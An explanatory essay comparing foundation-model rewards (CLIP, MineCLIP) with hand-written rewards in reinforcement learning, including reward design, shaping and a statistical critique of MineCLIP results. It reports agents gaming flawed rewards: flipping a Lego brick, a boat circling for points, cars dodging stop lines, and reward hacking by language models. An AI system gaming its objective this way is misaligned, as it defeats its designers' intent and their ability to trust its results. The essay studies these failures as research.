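# Evidence that foundation-model rewards capture designer intent better than hand-written rewards

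## Rewards, intent and two kinds of failure

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and traditionally a person wrote the code for calculating it. Since 2022 researchers have also tried getting rewards from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data that can score a picture of a robot against a sentence describing its task. They hope these rewards capture what the designer wants better than hand-written code does, but whether the experiments support this depends a good deal on what "better" means.

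### One task and its reward

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) studied a simulated robot that has to reach for a red Lego brick, grasp it and stack it on a blue one. The robot's arm and fingers have nine controllable joints in total.

The agent is the program that controls the arm. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the joints. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the brick is in place or time runs out. The *reward function* gives a number for each state or action, and the designer's wish for a stacked brick affects training only through these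 numbers. Training pushes the policy towards whatever makes their total, the *return*, large. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so with a discount factor γ just below 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

The simplest reward for the task is 1 when the red brick rests on the blue one and 0 otherwise. This *sparse* reward is close to what the designer means, but an untrained arm moving roughly at random will almost never stack a brick, so nearly every episode returns zero and the arm has almost nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward also scores partial progress, giving some reward for moving the gripper towards the brick and more for lifting it. Adding such terms is called reward shaping.

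Shaping can accidentally change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when it does not. The safe method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where the "potential" Φ can be any function of the state, such as one that rises as the brick nears its target. Over a long episode these terms cancel, leaving only a quantity that depends on where the agent started, so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles and the best policies stay the best. Any other added term, except one that only rescales the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping, which does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

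### CLIP as a source of reward

A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that relates images or video to text. One of the best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Vectors from both networks have the same number of entries, so an image can be compared with a text by *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them, calculated by dividing their dot product by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

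Training takes a batch of N images and their N captions, forms all N × N combinations, and adjusts both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. The networks thus learn to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion false pairings per batch. They had first tried to have the model predict the words of each caption, but switched because matching whole captions to images was far more efficient. A model can do well at this task without resolving every detail of a scene, because it needs only enough detail to tell a caption from the others in the batch.

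Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this similarity into a reward. The designer writes a sentence l describing the goal. At each step the simulator renders the state s as an image, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

R(s) = text(l) · image(s) / (‖text(l)‖ ‖image(s)‖)

For the Lego task, the sentence might be "a red Lego brick on top of a blue Lego brick". Every frame then gets a score, and frames that match the sentence better should score higher. Nobody has to write code about heights or contacts. The reward is dense, meaning it is available at every step, but it isn't guaranteed to rise steadily as the arm makes progress. Each score also depends on a single image, so anything the camera misses has no effect on it.

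Rocamonde and colleagues point out that the reward is still wrong if the sentence leaves out part of what the designer intends, or if the model generalises badly from the sentence. These two risks replace the risk of a faulty formula.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

An agent can end up doing something its designer did not want in two quite different ways.

*Reward misspecification* means that the reward itself favours the unwanted behaviour. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retells a well-known case from the Lego task. The designers had tied a reward to the height of the red brick's bottom face, because stacking the brick raises that face. The agent instead flipped the brick over, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward formula didn't require the top face to be above the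 bottom one or the brick to sit on the blue one. Hand-written rewards have failed in this way many times.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following even as its total reward became increasingly negative, although its observations included the reward it had received. Following the bot was a *proxy goal*, one that leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but can lead to different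 behaviour elsewhere.

The agent remained good at getting around obstacles throughout, as the definition requires. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which Shah and colleagues count as an ordinary loss of capability. Their definition requires that the agent be able to do the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other task. It does not require the network to represent a goal or have a desire. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known in a video game called CoinRun. In discussions of AI safety, the two failures are also called outer misalignment (for a wrong reward) and inner misalignment. The forum post *Reward Function Design* uses the second term for goal misgeneralization.

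A more faithful reward function would fix the Lego case directly. How it could help with the spheres is much less clear, because the reward there was already right. Two policies can score equally well in training and behave differently everywhere else. Shah and colleagues point out that which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

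### What "captures intent better" can mean

At least four different claims shelter under the phrase:

- The reward agrees with people's judgements of which behaviour succeeds.
- A policy trained on the reward succeeds at the task, by some measure independent of that reward.
- That policy does better than a policy trained on a hand-written reward.
- The policy keeps to the intended goal in situations where the correlations of its training break.

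Researchers can test agreement with people without training an agent at all. They show a person pairs of episodes, ask which is better, and check whether the reward function ranks each pair the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it for sets of pairs as

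(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P counts the pairs that person and reward rank alike, Q the pairs they rank oppositely, X₀ the pairs tied only under the reward and Y₀ the pairs tied only for the person. A score of 1 means the same preferences throughout, and −1 complete disagreement. Suppose a person has a definite preference in each of ten pairs. A dense reward that matches eight of them and reverses two scores 0.6. A sparse success check that matches six and ties the other four, because both episodes failed, scores 6/√60, or about 0.77. The check never contradicts the person, but it cannot rank a near miss above a hopeless attempt.

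Any such score depends on which episodes go into it. A reward function can rank ordinary attempts well and still fail on the unusual ones that an agent reaches while maximising it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with language models. Reward models that ranked a standard dataset accurately but ranked the trained model's own outputs poorly tended to produce *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises without the intended improvement.

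Most experiments train a policy and look at what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is weak evidence about the reward. A policy can fail under a good reward because the learning algorithm failed, and it can succeed under a bad one. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

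Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly. Their measure, the EPIC distance, first removes any potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a broad sample of transitions and converts it to √((1 − ρ)/2). A distance of 0 means the rewards match on that sample up to shaping and scale, and 1 means they are exactly opposed. The method needs a second reward to compare against. Rocamonde and colleagues had none for their harder tasks, so they had people label whether images showed the goal and used those labels instead.

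In both the spheres example and the A, B, C example, an agent behaves well in training and badly afterwards, but the two differ in what the reward function outputs in the new situation. The reward function penalised what the agent did in the spheres example, so the policy was at fault. In the A, B, C example, the learned reward would be higher for C than for B when A is out of reach, so the reward is at fault. Researchers testing whether a policy keeps its goal under changed conditions have to check the reward function's output under those conditions before they can tell which failure they have found.

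### Easier to learn from, or more faithful

A policy trained on a foundation-model reward may beat one trained on a hand-written reward even if the hand-written reward agrees better with human judgement. In the brick-stacking example, a sparse check for a stacked brick measures success about as faithfully as a reward can, but an agent trained on it may never stack anything. An agent trained on a CLIP score that happens to rise as the gripper approaches the brick may learn the task because that score is easier to learn from, even though it rates some failed episodes too highly.

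Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed the effect in a setting small enough to search thoroughly. Their agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its "fitness", the outcome the experimenters cared about, rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Thirst did not directly affect fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness an agent accumulated while learning from each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many did better than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. When the reward for avoiding thirst was too high, the agent did not eat often enough.

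If fitness stands for the designer's intent, a reward with a small penalty for thirst achieved that intent better than the reward that matched it most literally, because the agent's experience was limited. The learning algorithm eventually converges on an optimal policy, but the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps ends well before then, and the penalty gets it to the water sooner.

Razin and colleagues proved a related result for language models. The speed of learning depends on how far apart a reward model scores the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, which they measure as the variance of the reward. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely outputs nearly the same score. The gradient is then close to zero, and the policy learns slowly. In their theorem, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least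 in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold.

They also built a reward model that was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.111, by compressing the scores of their ground-truth reward while preserving their ranking. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on it raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, whose variance ran as high as 0.630 and whose accuracy on the policy's own outputs was at most 66%. For the first couple of passes through the data, one less accurate model even worked better than the ground-truth reward. With longer training, however, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell. The experiment used language models rather than robots, but it suggests a reason to distrust comparisons that stop early,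 since a reward that is easy to learn from can give better results at first and worse results later, when its errors begin to matter.

When a foundation-model reward outperforms a hand-written one, the strength of the evidence depends on how the hand-written reward was designed. Outperforming a sparse reward is weak evidence that the foundation-model reward captures the designer's intent, since almost any sensible dense reward might do the same. Outperforming a carefully shaped reward is more informative, though the foundation-model reward could still do better just because it is easier to learn from. A fairer test would add potential-based shaping to the sparse reward, which makes it denser without changing the optimal policies, or would compare both rewards with human judgements of the same episodes.

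### Who wrote the ground truth

Human judgement is expensive, so many experiments use the benchmark's own reward or success check in its place and call it the *ground-truth reward*. Somebody wrote that too. Rocamonde and colleagues worked with a simulated humanoid robot whose standard task is standing up, and the reward supplied with it depends on the height of the robot's centre of mass. A foundation-model reward that correlated perfectly with this one would agree with a formula about height. Whether it agreed with anybody's idea of standing would be a further question. (In the language-model experiments of Razin and colleagues, the ground truth was another reward model, standing in for human preferences.)

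*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is too complex to codify exactly, from the proxy reward that the agent optimises. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about the true one. The robot infers a range of rewards the designer might have meant and plans to avoid states where those rewards differ widely. In these terms, a benchmark's ground truth and a CLIP score are both proxies, so a high correlation between them shows only that the two proxies are similar. Where they disagree, someone has to look at the agent's behaviour to find out which is wrong.

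How much this matters varies with the task. A check that one brick rests on another is hard to dispute. But Gleave and colleagues note that a ground-truth reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. People most want a foundation-model reward for tasks where nobody has managed to write a good one. The humanoid's simulator has no reward for kneeling or doing the splits, so Rocamonde and colleagues had a person watch the robot to judge whether it had done either.

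## How hand-written rewards miss the intent

Most hand-written rewards either check only whether the task succeeded or compute a weighted sum of several quantities, with the designer choosing both the quantities and their weights. How much a foundation-model reward can improve on these depends on how often they go wrong and which part of the formula causes the problem.

### The boat that never finished its race

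OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The researchers used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing.

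The targets reappear some time after a boat hits them. In an isolated lagoon, the agent found three targets it could hit repeatedly by turning in a large circle and reaching each one just after it reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher than human players did on average, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

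The learning algorithm worked correctly here. Finishing the race earns a limited number of points, whereas circling earns more on every lap. Potential-based shaping would have removed this incentive, because it gives no net reward for going in circles.

One remedy OpenAI proposed was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward. This reward might prioritize finishing the race, because racing games usually have that goal. Researchers now hope to get something similar from foundation models. In the same post, OpenAI warned that the inference could be faulty, and that a neural network used as a reward could give high values to situations that match no reasonable goal.

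### Wrong success conditions and wrong shaping terms

In the flipped Lego brick example, the reward's *success condition* was wrong. It described the finished task incorrectly, so more training would not have fixed it. A reward can also describe the finished task correctly but go wrong in a *shaping term*, which the designer adds only to speed up learning. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) put CoastRunners in this second group, treating the targets as a shaping reward for getting round the course.

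Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give a recent example of a reward with the wrong condition in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised any car that crossed a stop line while the light was red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate simulator and estimated that 16% were of this kind. They attributed the other 84% to a mismatch between two hand-written rules. The training rule penalised touching the line on red, while the test simulator also penalised cars that had crossed the line earlier but were not fully inside the junction when the light changed. Gigaflow, an earlier system, committed very few violations with what appears to be a very similar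 rule, so agents don't always find the loophole in their reward.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that the reward of Roach, a popular driving agent, has a bad shaping term. The term rewards the car at every step for matching a target speed set by a simple rule, and the target at a red light is zero. Lights in the simulator are red most of the time, so some agents learned to stay stopped through a green light and collect easy reward at the next red. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights.

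Jaeger and colleagues went back to a plainer formula:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a minor offence such as speeding, and equals 1 otherwise. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a further T = 1. The car can complete at most 100% of a route, and it gets no reward while waiting at a light. With small training batches, the plain reward did worse than Roach's, scoring 21 against 34 on a measure that combines route completion with infractions. With batches four times larger, the plain reward scored 38 and Roach's scored 2. After training on 300 million samples, the plain reward scored 64.

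A foundation model could plausibly fix a wrong success condition, since a person can see that something is wrong with an upside-down brick or a car in the oncoming lane. It is less clear that a model would fix bad shaping. If the designer adds the model's score to the faulty shaping term, the agent may keep exploiting that term. If the score replaces the whole formula, it will often reward partial progress too.

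Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent from pursuing the goal. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually waits a long time before it can leave. If M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer rewards the stepping stone with 1 instead of −1, a twentieth of the goal's value. Under this altered reward, the agent does best by staying on the stepping stone forever, which earns 1 per step, compared with 0.21 for going round. Its true reward then falls to −1 per step, the worst possible.

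The danger arises when the agent can rarely return to the goal but can stay at the stepping stone or keep returning to it, as the boat did with its targets. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward learned from human choices can have the same fault. This happens because people often choose a state for what it will lead to, and the standard learning method counts that as reward for the state itself. A vision-language model that gives a high score to a gripper hovering near a brick could create a similar problem.

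Jaeger and colleagues deleted their bad shaping term without using a foundation model. Some hand-written rewards in later comparisons also have unnecessary terms. For example, the reward for Sweep Into includes a grasping term, although this simulated task only requires a robot arm to sweep an object into a hole.

### Rewards in published driving research

Single failures don't show how common bad formulas are. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping terms, such as those for staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Of the ten examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed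 whether it preserved the best policies.

The researchers then used the formulas to calculate the return for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten formulas, and seven of those gave the trip with the crash a higher return than staying parked.

Getting that order right isn't enough, because driving always carries some risk. Knox and colleagues asked what chance p of arriving safely would make a trip exactly as good as staying parked:

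G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* has an example with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, which looks like a sensible ranking. But the equation gives p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving over parking even when nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is a crash every 55 km.

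By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine published rewards. One of the nine was for a racing video game and should not be held to this standard. A heavy collision penalty could teach an untrained car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, or starting training from a policy that already drives fairly well.

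The review found these faults in the reward formulas. It did not find trained cars exploiting blatantly catastrophic loopholes, probably because designers had tuned such loopholes away. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work in the simulator where its designer watched the agent but still set the wrong trade-off elsewhere.

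### Experts designing rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched people design rewards. The 30 participants, mostly graduate students, had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. They had an hour to train an agent on a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. As before, a thirsty agent could not eat, and the aim was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, this time out of 200. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

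A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have specified the task exactly, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its performance with the best possible. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the experts had written a reward that failed to specify a simple task.

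One participant assigned rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. These values seem to rank the four conditions reasonably by how pleasant they are, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step. Leaving is risky because the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent arrives able to eat only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and otherwise it has to walk back at −1 per step. Most participants (83%) said they chose rewards by how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

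The study also undermines the common practice of judging a reward by how well agents trained on it do at the real task. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions this way, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07. A hand-written reward can therefore look poor because its designer tuned it for a different algorithm, and a foundation-model reward may beat it because of that mismatch. This evidence comes from one small gridworld.

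*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a similar study on a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Five of them could see which of two video clips an expert preferred and what return their reward gave to each, but they had no alignment score. Four of those five produced rewards that led to no landings on the pad, while the fifth achieved a 99% landing rate. The six who also saw the score averaged 63%.

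Some mistakes are visible in the weights. Two participants rewarded the craft for moving away from the pad and another rewarded it for crashing, and all three scored 0%. Agreement with the expert did not reliably predict the outcome, since a reward with an alignment score of 0.68 led to no successful landings and one with 0.62 led to 100%. One participant set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing, and with that reward the craft reached the pad only 17% of the time. Scarce feedback probably explains part of this, but the landing term's description also doesn't mention the pad.

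### Flawed rewards and more capable agents

A flawed reward may do little damage until the agent is good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by writing nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured performance with a separate "true" reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network and, in some settings, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

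In one traffic setting, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward was based on average commute time, while the flawed one used average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. For example, if ten cars travel at 20 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 18.2, higher than if all eleven travelled at 18, but the stationary car never finishes its commute.

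Five of the nine flawed rewards led to worse performance on the true reward, and in four of these the drop came suddenly as agents became more capable. Small agents' results showed little sign of this drop. Agents also hacked flawed rewards that correlated strongly and positively with the true reward over the agents' own episodes. This matters for foundation-model rewards because researchers often cite such a correlation to support them.

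Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed rewards, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Their true rewards are also disputable. In the insulin setting, the "true" reward minimised expected cost, while the "flawed" one minimised the patient's health risk, which many patients would prefer.

### The case for hand-written rewards

People can find errors in a hand-written reward by inspecting its formula. Without training any cars, Knox and colleagues found that seven rewards favoured crashing over parking, and a reader can spot the reversed signs in Lunar Lander in seconds. A neural network's score can't be checked this way, so finding its errors means testing it on many images.

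Reward formulas also take little compute. Sisask and colleagues trained one of their policies on 630 years of simulated driving in at most ten days, using a single graphics processor. At ten steps per simulated second, that is about 200 billion steps, or more than 200,000 per second of training. Their simulator represents cars and lanes as simple objects, so using a vision-language model would require rendering images and then processing each one.

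A plain success check is often exact. In a simulator, the program can read the position of every object, so a few lines of code can establish that a car has completed its route. Jaeger and colleagues' results suggest that, with enough data, such a reward can also be easier to learn from than a heavily shaped one. A physical robot has only its sensors, so its designer first has to build something that recognises success from a camera image. A vision-language model is much more useful there because the exact check is no longer available.

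## MineCLIP, a reward learned from Minecraft videos

In Minecraft, a video game about exploring, gathering and building in a world of blocks, a program can read from the game's state whether an agent has milked a cow, but there is no simple test for whether it has built a good haunted house. The game sets no score to maximise, so the reward has to come from elsewhere. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simulator with thousands of Minecraft tasks and trained a model called MineCLIP, which supplies the reward by comparing video of the agent's play with a sentence describing the task. They concluded that MineCLIP was competitive with carefully engineered hand-written rewards, but their results support only a weaker claim.

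### From gameplay videos to a reward

People who record Minecraft videos often talk about what they are doing. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, about 33 years of footage, with their transcripts. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and kept 640,000 matching passages, each paired with a clip of up to 16 seconds from around the same moment. Nobody checked these pairs by hand, so a narrator may be talking about sheep while the screen shows something else.

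MineCLIP starts from OpenAI's CLIP. Its image network turns each of 16 frames into a vector, and a further step combines these into one vector for the whole clip. Fan and colleagues tried two versions of this step. The attention variant uses a small transformer that takes frame order into account. The averaging variant takes the mean, so it gives a clip the same score whether it runs forwards or backwards. Training then works as it does for CLIP, but changes only the last two layers of CLIP's original networks.

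To reward an agent, MineCLIP takes the last 16 frames of its first-person view and compares them with the task sentence and with several other sentences. For "shear a sheep", the others might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The similarities become a probability P that the clip matches the task sentence and not one of the alternatives. With N sentences in total, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

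where 1/N is the probability that blind guessing would give. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft system, uses 31 alternatives, so N is 32 and a clip with P = 0.5 earns about 0.47. The designer therefore has to write more than one sentence, because the reward also depends on the list of alternatives.

The formula also matters a great deal. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, success fell from 83.5% to 0% at hunting a cow and from 64.5% to 8.6% at milking one, even though the two formulas differ by at most 1/N at each step. For targets that stay still, such as a portal, agents rewarded with P tended to stare at the object without approaching it. For those tasks, the researchers instead rewarded the change in P from one step to the next, but this version also scored 0% at hunting cows. With MineCLIP, the designer doesn't have to write terms for distance and hits, but someone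 still has to find a formula that works.

### Eight tasks with a success check

Eight of the twelve tasks in the main experiment have an exact success check. Four of these involve farm animals and four involve fighting monsters. Fan and colleagues trained one agent for each group of four. The animal tasks include other animals as distractors, and the agent fails if it acts on the wrong one.

The manual reward for hunting a cow gives the agent 200 for the kill, 5 for each hit, and 1 for each unit of distance it moves closer than its previous closest approach. The distance comes from the simulator's internal state, which MineCLIP has no access to. The manual reward for fighting monsters counts only hits and the kill.

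Agents trained with MineCLIP also received a reward from the success check. The check also affected training through *self-imitation*, in which an agent learns to copy its earlier episodes if they succeeded or earned an unusually high return. So a hand-written rule defined success under both rewards, and MineCLIP replaced only the shaping terms that guide the agent towards it. The experiment therefore can't show whether MineCLIP could specify "hunt a cow" on its own.

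The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The bottom row is the unweighted average across the eight tasks.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Manual reward | Success check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
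| Hunt sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Combat pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Combat enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 37.2 | 17.4 | 44.6 | 7.2 |

MineCLIP clearly helped agents learn. Agents rewarded only by the success check almost always failed, except against spiders, and adding the score from MineCLIP's attention variant raised the average success rate from about 7% to 37%. But a sparse reward is a weak baseline, and the manual reward did better than MineCLIP, averaging 44.6%.

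Fan and colleagues say that MineCLIP outperformed the manual reward on three tasks. The attention variant did so on only two, and its lead on milking a cow was 1.7 points. Only the averaging variant beat the manual reward at fighting zombies, but it never succeeded at hunting a cow and averaged 17.4% overall. Choosing the better variant for each task after seeing the results overstates MineCLIP's performance. On the two sheep tasks, both variants did far worse than the manual reward.

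### What p = 0.40 can show

Fan and colleagues compared the attention variant with the manual reward using a paired t-test on the eight pairs of success rates. They got p = 0.40 and concluded that the two rewards are comparable. The p-value means that if the rewards were equally good on average, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The test therefore found no evidence of a difference, but that isn't evidence that the rewards are equally good, especially with only eight pairs.

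The individual gaps range from 40 points in the manual reward's favour to 35 points in MineCLIP's. They average 7.4 points in the manual reward's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 points in its favour to 12 points in MineCLIP's. To show that two rewards are equally good, researchers would first have to choose a gap small enough to ignore, such as five points either way, and then show that the whole interval fits within it. This interval is 39 points wide, about four times the ten points that margin would allow.

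Even that probably understates the uncertainty, because the test treats the eight tasks as independent even though four tasks at a time shared the same agents. Results also varied widely between training runs. The manual reward's 48.3% on hunting a cow has a spread of 35.9 points across its three runs, which is about as large as the most impressive win in the table, 35 points.

The sheep results also don't prove that MineCLIP's score was a bad reward for the sheep tasks. Fan and colleagues later trained a single agent on all twelve tasks by having it copy successful episodes from the earlier training. It sheared a sheep 73.5% of the time, up from 12.1%, while its success at hunting a cow fell to 46.8%. Changing how the agent learned affected the results as much as any change of reward had.

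CLIP without the Minecraft training scored 0% on all eight tasks. On the spider task, the success check alone reached 47.8%, so adding the CLIP score must have pushed agents away from the goal. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP failed because Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. Unadapted CLIP has done better in other environments, such as Rocamonde and colleagues' simulated humanoid.

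### Four tasks that MineCLIP scored itself

The other four tasks are finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. They had no success check and no manual reward, so the whole reward came from MineCLIP. Success was also scored with MineCLIP's attention variant. By that measure, agents trained on the same variant dug a hole in 91.6% of episodes and laid carpet in 97.6%, but found the portal in only 37.4% and the ocean in 33.4%.

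An agent that learns to exploit an error in MineCLIP's reward would also score well when MineCLIP evaluates it. To check MineCLIP's evaluations, Fan and colleagues had people label 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that are identified. The attention variant of MineCLIP scored between 97.4 and 100 out of 100, whereas labeling every episode a success would score 67.

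That is strong agreement on the labelled episodes, but a model that can sort finished episodes into good and bad can still be a poor reward for guiding an agent through an episode. Unadapted CLIP scored 98.4 on finding an ocean, yet agents trained on its score found one only 9.9% of the time. It scored 80.6 on digging a hole, and its agents never dug one. Its agreement with people was worst on finding a portal (48.7), the task where its agents succeeded most often (26.3%).

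Agreement was also weaker on harder tasks. When Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on YouTube clips of more complicated activities, the attention variant scored 95.9 for riding a minecart but 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house. People most need a model's judgement on tasks with no obvious success check, and building a house is a better example of these than laying carpet.

Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on MineCLIP's reward for the sentence "dig a hole" and another on a reward of their own. The MineCLIP agent tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. The other agent stood in its hole and kept digging downwards. Jiang and Lu consider both behaviours reasonable readings of the sentence. If the designer wanted a deep hole, the sentence left that out,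 and making the model better at recognising holes would not correct the omission.

### New weather, light and terrain

Fan and colleagues also tested their agents, without further training, in 27 scenes with unfamiliar combinations of weather, lighting and terrain. The success rate stayed at about 65% for milking a cow, but fell from 83.5% to 55.9% for hunting a cow, from 80.5% to 62.1% for fighting a spider and from 47.3% to 39.9% for fighting a zombie.

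Fan and colleagues compared these agents with others whose policy used the original CLIP image network. The comparison agents' success rates fell much more, from 90.0% to 29.2% at milking a cow and from 72.7% to 16.7% at hunting one. MineCLIP's reward may not explain the difference, because the more robust agents also used MineCLIP's image network, with its weights frozen, to process each camera image. A network trained on varied Minecraft footage should make it easier for an agent to recognise a cow in the rain, whatever reward it learned from. Fan and colleagues attribute the robustness to this pretraining.

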